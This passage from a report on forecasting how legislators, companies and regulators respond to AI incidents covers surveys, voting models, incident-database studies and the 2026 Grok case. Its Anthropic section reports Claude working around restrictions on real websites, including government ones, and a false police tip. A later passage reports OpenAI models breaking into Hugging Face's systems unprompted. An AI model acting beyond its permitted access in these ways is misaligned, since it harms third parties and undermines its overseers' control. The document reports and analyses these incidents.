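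With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. However, the researchers drew a separate sample each time, so they could not tell whether individual officials changed their minds. Officials who wanted regulation may instead have become more likely to respond. This would explain the whole rise only if supporters were more than twice as likely as other officials to respond in 2023, after being equally likely in 2022, so it probably explains only part of the rise.

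Even if officials changed their minds, ChatGPT may not have been the direct cause. The second wave overlapped with the May 2023 expert statement on extinction risk, and the public was becoming more concerned at the same time. Officials may have been responding to their voters, or both may have been responding to the news.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff studied whether the public leads federal policymakers on AI or follows them. He tracked how both groups wrote about AI over time and used models that test whether one group's past messages help predict the other's later ones. Public attention to AI tended to come before policymakers' attention. But the public influenced policymakers only when it discussed AI's economic side, and it had no special role in drawing attention to ethics. If this still holds, an AI failure that freezes card payments for two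 days should get Congress's attention more easily than a biased hiring program would. However, a third factor that affected both groups but reached the public first could produce the same pattern.

The lack of movement on specific policies matters more for forecasting laws, because an official can decide that somebody should regulate AI without preferring any particular bill. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes a policy expert who says congressional aides increasingly arrive with only the instruction that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

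### Where state legislators agree and disagree

Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators more detailed questions. They found that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more on other questions.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
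| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans replied, so a gap of less than about 18 points could be due to chance. The larger gaps suggest that the response to an incident will depend on what the AI was being used for. A wrongful arrest would probably divide the parties more than a robotaxi crash.

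The researchers also studied four state AI laws from 2019 to 2022, and an earlier failure played a part in one of them. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on programs that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the programs could be racially biased. Opponents called this speculative, and the bill narrowly passed a House committee. But a witness had described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and this interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the programs were free of bias but kept one to open them to public inspection. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

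The Medicaid case had nothing to do with courts, which may be why it helped. It made the bill look like one about government use of technology rather than about race and crime. The trade association for bail bond insurers was also central to drafting the bill, because programs that lead to more releases threaten its members' income. One case can't show whether the bill would have passed without the Medicaid story. The researchers chose only bills that became law, so they could not see how often a similar story had failed to persuade anyone.

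### An experiment by email

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of a story from the effect of lobbying. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages contained a narrative, expert information or, for comparison, only background on the think tank, and each emphasised either technological competition or ethics. They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to read more, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended one.

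| Content of the email | Engagement relative to background only |
|---|---|
| Expert information | 28% higher |
| Narrative | 34% higher |

Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives work as well as expert information, and that emphasizing ethics works as well as emphasizing competition. The increases are relative, so they may be small in absolute terms. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the background email (an invented figure), between 13 and 14 would have responded to a narrative. Offices responded more often in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

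One of the narratives described a real AI incident, the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly accused because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Another described growing competition between the United States and China. The two themes drew similar interest, so legislators may pay no more attention to an account of an AI failure than to a warning about falling behind China, and that warning could lead them to vote the other way.

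### From a click to a vote

Clicks are better evidence about which subjects will get a hearing than about which bills will pass. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an intern, wanted to know more. It takes a second, doesn't commit the legislator to anything, and is invisible to donors and party leaders. An opponent of regulation might click to learn what the other side is planning, while a supporter who has already decided how to vote might not bother.

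Because Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned offices to receive either a narrative or only background, researchers could run a stricter test by comparing the two groups' later votes on AI bills. One email is unlikely to change many votes, so even 7,300 offices might be too few to detect an effect.

Field experiments can use stronger treatments and better outcome measures. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about pending proposals, to measure its effect on their support. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), uses field experiments to study staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussions. Researchers could use the same design after an AI incident by offering a briefing to a random half of the legislators and recording who sponsors or votes for a related bill.

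The British campaign group ControlAI offers a more detailed record of the steps after first contact. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes a campaign that began with about three staff working on Parliament and no contacts there. Politicians attended briefings and signed a statement, and two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026 MPs from several parties tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A Labour MP also introduced ControlAI's own bill against superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. There was no comparison group and AI was in the news throughout, so some of this might have happened without the campaign.

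### What congressional aides want and what they expect

Much of the recent evidence on Congress comes from surveys of aides. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports a survey in which 96% of Democratic aides and 77% of Republican aides chose government over private industry as the main regulator of AI. The headline figure of 86% is the average of those two numbers, so it is the true share of all respondents only if the parties were equally represented. HillFaith also reports a survey from early 2026 in which 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules and 37% wanted only federal ones. Neither report gives a sample size. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the average age of congressional aides at 27, so many of them are too junior to have much say in how their boss votes.

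Aides were much less confident that Congress would act. In April 2026, only 11% (5% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans) thought it likely to pass a federal AI framework before the end of its term, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). These surveys are small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024) covered 118 senior staff. If the 2026 survey was about as large, the party percentages represent about three Democrats and eleven Republicans.

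An earlier edition of Punchbowl News' survey found that 13% of aides expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year, and Congress did not. This is only weak evidence that aides forecast well, because anyone who assumed that most bills fail would have made the same prediction. The share of aides who call a law likely also isn't the probability that it will pass. If every aide believed the chance was 40%, none would call it likely.

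Aides can favour regulation but expect none, because they disagree about its form and party leaders largely control which bills get a vote. In September 2026, after a series of warnings from the AI industry, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asked AI companies to regulate themselves and ruled out a moratorium, citing China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately. Most members were about to leave until after the November election (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The two leaders' views and the calendar are probably more useful for forecasting whether a law will pass than the answers of a hundred aides.

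### Avoiding blame

After an incident, politicians have to consider whether voters will blame them. In a survey of nearly 1,000 American state legislators by the political scientist David Broockman, only 15% agreed that voters usually know whom in government to blame for a policy they dislike, according to Good Authority's *Our elected officials aren't feeling very accountable*.

Politicians elsewhere have similar doubts. In 2022 and 2023, researchers surveyed 982 national and regional politicians in 11 countries, not including the United States, and asked more than 12,000 citizens the same questions. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to think that voters blame governments for events outside their control, care mostly about the short term and vote on single issues. The average difference on each question was more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Such beliefs seem to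 affect decisions. Canadian local politicians who thought voters were short-sighted were more likely to choose short-term solutions.

A simple calculation shows how blame could hold back a safety law and then suddenly help it. Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to oppose mandatory tests for AI agents. The expected cost of opposing them is:

Expected votes lost = chance of an incident before the election × chance that voters connect it with the legislator × votes lost if they do

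Suppose, using invented figures, that a legislator sees a 10% chance of an AI incident, a 5% chance that voters would connect it with a vote against testing, and a loss of 8 percentage points if they did. The expected loss from opposing the tests is 0.04 points. If supporting them carries a 50% chance of an industry campaign that would lose the legislator one point, the expected loss from supporting them is 0.5 points, so opposing them is safer. Now suppose an AI agent freezes card payments. The legislator raises the chance of another incident to 30% and the chance that voters would make the connection to 50%. The expected loss from opposing the tests rises to 1.2 points, so supporting them is safer.

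The switch could be brief, because the chance that voters make the connection falls again as they forget. Legislators also have easier ways to avoid blame than passing a law, such as questioning the company's chief executive at a televised hearing, calling for an inquiry or blaming the regulator. Voters who reward relief spending but not preparation make these options more attractive. If legislators act to avoid blame, we should therefore expect plenty of visible activity after an incident, and new laws mainly where voters could easily blame particular people for inaction.

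### Placing legislators and bills on a scale

If a bill does reach a vote, a forecaster can use legislators' past votes to predict it. The usual tool is an ideal-point model, which gives each legislator a position on a scale, often from left to right. The position is the legislator's "ideal point". A common version is:

Chance of voting yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

Here x is the legislator's position, and c is the point on the scale where a legislator is equally likely to vote either way. b measures how sharply the bill divides legislators on either side of c. If b is negative, legislators on the left are more likely to vote yes. A computer searches for the values of x, b and c that make the recorded votes most probable, without using the text of the bills.

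Scales of this kind, such as Chen and Kappelman's scale of state legislators' positions on guns, work well for issues with many votes and settled sides. Where parties enforce discipline, votes show much less about individual legislators' views. In May 2025, British MPs voted 286 to 88 against a clause that would have made AI companies comply with British copyright law. TheyWorkForYou (2025) classes this as a vote of the opposition against the government, with 272 MPs absent. A model fitted to votes like this one would mostly separate government MPs from opposition MPs.

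AI may split both parties in the United States. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to restrain technology companies and slow AI down, or pragmatists from both parties could unite to speed up its adoption.

Consider­ing a hypothetical legislature with one member from each of these four groups, past votes on taxes and spending place the members at −2, −1, +1 and +2. A typical bill from the left has c = 0 and b = −2. After an AI incident, a bill to slow AI development comes to a vote, and the forecaster assumes it will divide members in the same way.

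| Member | Position | Forecast chance of yes | Vote | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | −2 | 0.98 | Yes | 0.00 |
| Pragmatic Democrat | −1 | 0.88 | No | 0.78 |
| Pragmatic Republican | +1 | 0.12 | No | 0.01 |
| Populist Republican | +2 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.96 |

The Brier score is 0.44, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Other values of b and c can't fix this, because the formula can only make a yes vote steadily more or less likely as a member's position moves from left to right. It can't make yes votes likely at both ends and unlikely in the middle. Even with the votes already known, the best fit for this bill is b = 0, which gives every member a 50% chance of voting yes.

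Adding a second scale for attitudes to the technology industry lets the model fit the vote after the fact. Suppose the progressive and the populist are at +1 on this scale and the two pragmatists are at −1. If votes on the bill depend only on this scale, with b = 2 and c = 0, the model gives the first pair an 88% chance of voting yes and the second pair 12%, and the Brier score falls to 0.01. But the forecaster worked out those positions from the vote itself. To predict it, they would have needed earlier votes that divided members in the same way, and a new kind of incident may produce the first such vote.

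Legislators have split differently in votes on different AI bills. In Colorado, a 2021 law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Jacobson and colleagues found that a year later, some of the Republicans who had spoken against it supported limits on facial recognition. Aides' views don't always follow left-right lines either. HillFaith reports that Democratic aides were the most opposed to the government taking ownership stakes in AI companies.

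Until there are more votes on AI, a forecaster could estimate positions on the second scale from public statements, sponsorship of earlier technology bills and donations. Some researchers ask language models to imitate individual legislators for the same purpose. With any of these methods, the forecaster must also guess what the bill will say, because its final text may not exist on the day of the incident and a single amendment can change who supports it. In Idaho, dropping the requirement on bias helped turn a narrow committee vote into a unanimous one.

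## Records of how companies and regulators respond

A company can respond to an AI incident much faster than a legislature, because it can switch off a feature the same afternoon without winning a vote. To predict what companies will do, forecasters can use theories of how organisations react to failure, most of which predate modern AI, or records of what companies and regulators did after past AI incidents.

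### What organisation research predicts

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that firms search for solutions mainly when they have a problem. Firms look first near the symptom and near what they already do, and tend to stop at the first solution that seems good enough. If an AI agent froze a bank's card payments, the bank would probably start by blocking the action that caused the freeze. It would not ask whether an agent should manage payments at all unless smaller fixes kept failing.

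Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives a reason to expect such fixes to disappoint. In some systems, the parts interact in complex ways and each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small failures then combine in ways nobody foresaw, and accidents become a normal property of the system. Blocking one combination does little to prevent others. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI built into company workflows has both features, because a model's output can pass through several automated steps and become a decision that is hard to reverse.

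Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tested whether organisations that launch rockets learn from failure. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, they studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, after five years they would retain about 56% of what they had learned from failures (0.89⁵ ≈ 0.56) and less than 1% of what they had learned from successes.

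But they learned little from near misses and small failures. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. The next year the same kind of fault destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. If AI companies behave the same way, they will learn little from an incident that does little harm, even if it reveals the fault that later causes a disaster.

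*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the statistics behind results like these. The usual method is a regression that predicts whether each attempt fails from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. The researchers tested this method on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failing, so there was no learning to find. The regression still indicated that failures made later failures significantly less likely.

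Of the attempts that come after exactly two failures, all succeed except the last, which is the third failure. The same is true after three or four failures. Within each group, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest, so the regression estimates that successes make failure more likely. Because the overall failure rate is flat, the estimated effect of earlier failures has to offset this, so they appear to make failure less likely.

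The researchers then avoided the problem by looking at how the outcome of one liver transplant affected the next few, and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. They did not reanalyse the rocket launches, so Madsen and Desai may still be right. But fieldwork also gives reasons to doubt that organisations learn from failure. When the management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame, they usually said 2–5%. They said that their organisations treated 70–90% as blameworthy, which gives staff a reason to hide failures. Desai also told the University of Colorado Denver that managers may fire people when they should be studying what went wrong.

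It is therefore safer to predict that a company will make a narrow fix after an incident than that it will have fewer incidents afterwards.

### Responses in 9,705 incident entries

The largest study of responses to AI incidents is by Popchanovska and colleagues. They took 9,705 entries from three public repositories (the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC) and used one news article for each entry. A language model listed the post-incident actions reported in each article, then gave the entry up to five of 32 labels, such as "incident investigation". It found at least one action in 6,902 entries and labelled all but nine of these.

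| Reported response | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the AI system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other payments or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training, or support for staff and people affected | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial, or refusal to act | 3.3–4.4% |

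One incident can involve several of these responses. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the problems and restored the service that spring. It also said it believed it had been complying with the law.

Lawsuits are public and many fixes aren't, so the figures don't show that companies are more likely to face legal action than to fix their systems. Denial is probably much more common than 3–4%, because a company's silence rarely leads to an article. The researchers also count a company's defence in court as part of the lawsuit, not as denial.

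An announcement also counts as an action. In January 2023, after errors in AI-written articles, the technology news site CNET told its staff it would stop using AI to write articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Someone who read only the January news would record a withdrawal. Using one article per incident makes this kind of mistake more likely, and can also miss slow responses such as court rulings.

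To check the labels, two people independently labelled 300 entries. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both people chose by the number that either chose. For example, if one person chose "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other chose "investigation" and "compensation", they would share one of three labels and score 0.33.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Identical sets of labels |
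|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 0.66 | 27% |
| Model and person 1 | 0.76 | 48% |
| Model and person 2 | 0.81 | 55% |

The model's labels matched each person's labels more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. This is some evidence of consistency, but the model and both people worked only from the names of the labels, without the definitions. They could agree on what "incident response and recovery" seems to mean and still apply it differently from how the researchers defined it.

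The share of entries with no reported response also varied, from 5% in the AI Incident Database to 18% in AIAAIC and 35% in the OECD's monitor. Differences in company behavior don't explain all of this gap, because the model also gave the "no mitigation" result to articles that didn't describe an actual incident, and the OECD's monitor collects hazards as well as incidents.

### Who answers for the harm

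*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used the AI Incident Database to examine whether the organisations responsible for an AI system answer for the harm it causes. In 2023 the database's editors began tagging reports that contained an official response from a developer or deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use). By March 2025, 48 of the database's 962 incidents had at least one tagged report. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that only five were official statements the organisation had volunteered. Most of the others were comments to journalists or the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators.

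Together with Popchanovska and colleagues' results, this gives three very different response rates for the same database.

| What counts as a response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Any action by anybody, as reported in one article | 95% (1,136 of 1,200) |
| A report that the editors tagged as a response | 5% (48 of 962) |
| An official statement that the organisation volunteered | At most 0.5% (5 reports, 962 incidents) |

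The two lower figures would be somewhat higher if the editors had tagged responses from the beginning. Even so, the base rate for "Will there be a response?" could be 95% or less than 1%, depending on what the forecaster means by it.

Richards and colleagues found that, in the few official statements, organisations promised to improve but said nothing about what they had learned or would do differently. One statement was a blog post by a Microsoft vice president, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, about a chatbot the company released in 2016 that was posting racist messages within a day. Another company published a report after its security robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre.

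Who was harmed may affect the response. After Tay offended users, Microsoft wrote a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative because it comes from very few cases. Users got better responses where a regulator had authority over the harm.

Incidents in which nobody could identify either the developer or the deployer of the AI made up 9% of the database but 29% of incidents with tagged responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from other people. Responsibility is clearer when the same organisation both developed and deployed the AI, but such incidents made up 45% of the database and only 33% of those with tagged responses.

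In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of its female students had circulated among other students. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated and a 14-year-old student went to Washington to lobby for a law. The police never recovered any of the images, but the state committed to drafting legislation and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. Richards and colleagues think that the lack of any existing remedy drove the demands for legislation. The federal bill fits Kingdon's theory, because its sponsors already had it ready.

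This suggests forecasting companies' and legislators' responses separately. Victims can sue a company that is clearly responsible, which may reduce some of the pressure on legislators. A new law may be the only remedy people can ask for when there is nobody to sue.

### Matching incidents to legal duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, checked reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for evidence of the safeguards described in nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A program searched the reports for keywords such as "recall" and "investigation", and combined the results with other details in the incident database.

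In 57.5% of incidents, there was evidence that somebody had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Only 9.4% had evidence of continuous monitoring. For 77.1%, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a high-risk system is in use. This broadly fits Cyert and March, since companies seem to respond to problems after they occur and do less to look for them beforehand.

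The figure of 77.1% is not the share of companies that broke the law, because the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, so it could not have applied to the earlier incidents, and a company may monitor its systems without any journalist mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues did not check the program's coding against experts' judgements. Their figure of 57.5% for withdrawals is more than twice what Popchanovska and colleagues found. The samples differ, but a keyword search may also record a withdrawal when an article mentions the suspension of an employee.

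Mumtaz and colleagues found full or partial compliance with the monitoring rule in 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective improvement a company can make. However, the program used the way an incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring, so a company that found its own incident was likely to pass, whatever else it did. The gap is at least partly a product of this scoring.

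Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. The share that companies detect is probably higher, because they can fix a fault before anyone outside hears of it. But when an incident becomes public, a forecaster can usually expect the company to be responding to someone else's account.

### Seventeen events in self-driving cars

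Counting responses doesn't show whether they changed anything. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether responses made a difference for self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using 75 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between July 2014 and February 2025. They chose 17 events that might have affected the number of incidents: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three milestones such as the launch of a driverless service.

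For each event, they compared the average monthly number of incidents in the six months before it with the average in the six months after. They expressed the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the monthly number usually varies.

Abraham and colleagues made 17 comparisons, so some could look significant by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Abraham and colleagues therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant. None of the 17 effects was significant after the correction. The table shows six of them, each with a corrected p-value of 0.705, far above the usual 0.05 threshold.

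| Event | Date | Change in monthly incidents (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in a Tesla using Autopilot | May 2016 | +0.84 |
| First federal policy on automated vehicles | September 2016 | −1.17 |
| Second federal policy | September 2017 | +1.97 |
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Uber suspends testing | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Cruise pauses its robotaxis | October 2023 | +0.37 |

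Abraham and colleagues expected nine of the events to raise the number of incidents and eight to lower it, but the number moved in the expected direction for only six of the 17.

The two Uber rows have the same result because they cover the same months. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the company suspended testing within days. The death might have led to more incident reports by drawing journalists' attention to self-driving cars, while the suspension might have led to fewer by taking cars off the road. The estimate of −0.68 combines both effects. It could mean that the death added 0.5 and the suspension subtracted 1.18, or that the death had no effect. Monthly data can't separate events that are days apart, and this problem is worse when companies respond faster.

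Abraham and colleagues interpret the lack of significant effects as a sign of rapid responses. A simpler explanation is that there were too few incidents. The database recorded none in 57% of months and never more than four in a month, so comparing one six-month period with another could detect only a very large change.

The database also partly measures news coverage. Cruise, a robotaxi company, paused its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The number of incidents recorded in the database then rose slightly, probably because the press was paying more attention. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, and in those reports Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Official records like these are better for detecting a company's response. But the collisions fell because the cars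 were off the road, so the fall doesn't show that they became safer. Testing that would require data on collisions per mile after the cars returned.

### Deepfakes and the missing operator

A few companies run nearly all self-driving cars, under government permits. After the Tempe death, regulators knew which company to contact, and Uber could stop all its cars. No company controls deepfake software in this way. People had copied the main open-source tools thousands of times before any rules existed, and nobody can recall the copies from anonymous users around the world.

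Abraham and colleagues argue that this explains why trends in the two kinds of incident differed. Self-driving incidents rose after the best-known crashes and fell back within a year. Deepfake incidents, adjusted for news attention and tool availability, rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of the study.

Abraham and colleagues also tested 22 laws, company policies and international agreements on deepfakes, this time comparing the three months before and after each. The EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety, had no significant effect. A TikTok policy of August 2020 coincided with a significant fall of 1.78 standard deviations. They conclude that rules can work when they apply to a platform that controls what people share.

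The explanation is plausible, but the TikTok result is weak evidence for it. The database was recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so the six months around the policy would normally contain about two. One incident more or fewer could have changed the result. Facebook's launch of a deepfake-detection competition around the same time coincided with a significant rise of almost the same size, and it is hard to see why the competition would have caused more deepfakes.

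Abraham and colleagues also draw opposite conclusions from similar results. They found no significant effect for either self-driving cars or the AI Act, but inferred from the first that companies had responded quickly and from the second that the law could not reach the people making deepfakes. Both inferences may be true, but telling the two cases apart requires knowing who controls the technology, which the statistics don't include. A forecaster can find that out on the day of an incident by asking whether one organisation could switch the system off.

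The Westfield case shows how the lack of an operator may make a new law more likely, because victims have no other remedy, but also less effective once it passes.

### Anthropic's incident report and training delay

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and work inside the company. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

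The fix was close to the problem, as Cyert and March would expect. It stopped the model from reaching the websites during tests, but did not by itself make the model less inclined to work around restrictions. Still, the suspension went further than changing only the tests that had gone wrong, and it followed incidents that did little harm. A forecaster who relied on the rocket launches would probably have expected a smaller response.

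One of these incidents was the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic disclosed to them 81 days later. The tip did no harm because it was marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Under Mumtaz and colleagues' method, this case could count as evidence of good monitoring because the company found the problem itself. Recording how many days it took to discover an incident would be more informative than recording only who discovered it.

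On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a much bigger measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement came 135 days after the false tip and 52 days after the incident report. A researcher who counted every safety measure within six months of an incident as a response to it would count the delay as a response to both.

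Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. His statement isn't conclusive, since a company may prefer to seem careful rather than embarrassed into acting. But the timing isn't good evidence of a link either, because AI companies now announce safety measures so often that one will come soon after almost any incident. Researchers could look for documents that show when the company began planning the delay, or check whether competitors without a similar incident took similar steps in the same months.

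Companies' responses to AI incidents would be easier to predict if companies said in advance what they would do. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and contain little about how to coordinate with others when prevention fails. Preparing for that is expensive for each company, while the benefits are spread across society, so companies tend to do too little. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file dated plans for particular scenarios, including what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies that failed to act when a trigger occurred could lose a financial bond.

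Nobody has tested the proposal, and companies might file vague plans to keep their options open. But specific plans would give forecasters a prediction to start from. If Anthropic had filed a plan to delay training whenever a model acted on outside websites without permission, forecasters would have good reason to connect the November delay with the October report.

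## Two AI incidents of 2026 and the policy that followed

Large collections of incidents show how often companies and regulators respond, but tracing how a particular law came about requires a dated record of what officials were doing before the incident. There are good records of this kind for two incidents of 2026. In January, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people on Musk's social network X, and binding new rules followed in Britain and the European Union. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. By early December, Congress had passed no AI safety law in response.

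### Grok, January 2026

On 3 January Reuters reported that Grok was producing nearly nude images of real people, including minors, at users' request. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026).

*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) lists what governments did up to 16 January. The incident has no obvious starting date, because the list shows that Australia's online safety regulator had been receiving complaints since late 2025 and that prosecutors in Paris confirmed an investigation on 2 January. The table measures time from the Reuters report and adds the later laws.

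| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after 3 January |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | India sends X a formal notice | 0 |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, demands an explanation | 2 |
| 8 January | European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | 5 |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia restricts access | 7–8 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 9 |
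| 14 January | X announces limits on editing images of real people | 11 |
| 6 February | UK offence of creating intimate deepfakes comes into force | 34 |
| 29 April | UK Crime and Policing Act becomes law | 116 |
| 27 July | EU amendment containing a ban comes into force | 205 |
| 2 December | The EU ban starts to apply | 333 |

X first limited image creation to paying subscribers. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called this "monetising abuse" in her *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026). X then said that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. According to LBC's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash* (2026), it also promised to stop users generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which made that restriction depend on laws that countries already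 had.

It is hard to tell which government's pressure led X to act. By 14 January, two countries had cut off access, and Britain and India were demanding answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also opened an investigation and told Musk in a letter that Grok might be breaking state laws. Andrews notes in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban* that X acted shortly after Bonta did. The British government later said its criticism had led to the change. These events happened within days of each other, so their timing can't show which one moved X, just as timing could not separate the effects of the Uber crash from those of Uber's suspension of testing.

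Andrews cites a non-profit, AI Forensics, which found that users could also get around the restrictions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Abraham and colleagues argued that rules on deepfakes can work when one platform controls what people share. X controlled Grok and could have switched off its image tool on the first day, but it took 11 days to announce a partial fix, so a company's ability to stop a harm isn't enough to predict that it will.

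The formal investigations moved much more slowly than the politicians' statements. On 12 January Kendall told MPs that Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months", but in October Ofcom had only just begun deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, moved faster than it had signalled. Its spokesperson said on 8 January that the order to keep documents did not mean a new formal investigation, but the Commission opened one before the end of the month.

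### Which British measures came first

Britain's fastest legal change was to bring into force an existing section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask somebody else to create one. Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, told a committee of MPs on 15 January that the offence would apply from 6 February. One member of the House of Lords had been asking the government to start enforcing it since the previous June, according to Hansard's *Social Media* (2026), the record of a debate on 14 January.

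Before the scandal, the government had also promised to ban nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. MLex reported the plan on 18 December in *UK confirms plans to ban nudification apps* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child abuse imagery, had campaigned for a ban for months, according to its *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed*. On 12 January Kendall told MPs "I can today confirm" that the ban would go into a policing bill already before Parliament. Anyone who started taking notes on 3 January would have recorded the ban as a new response to Grok.

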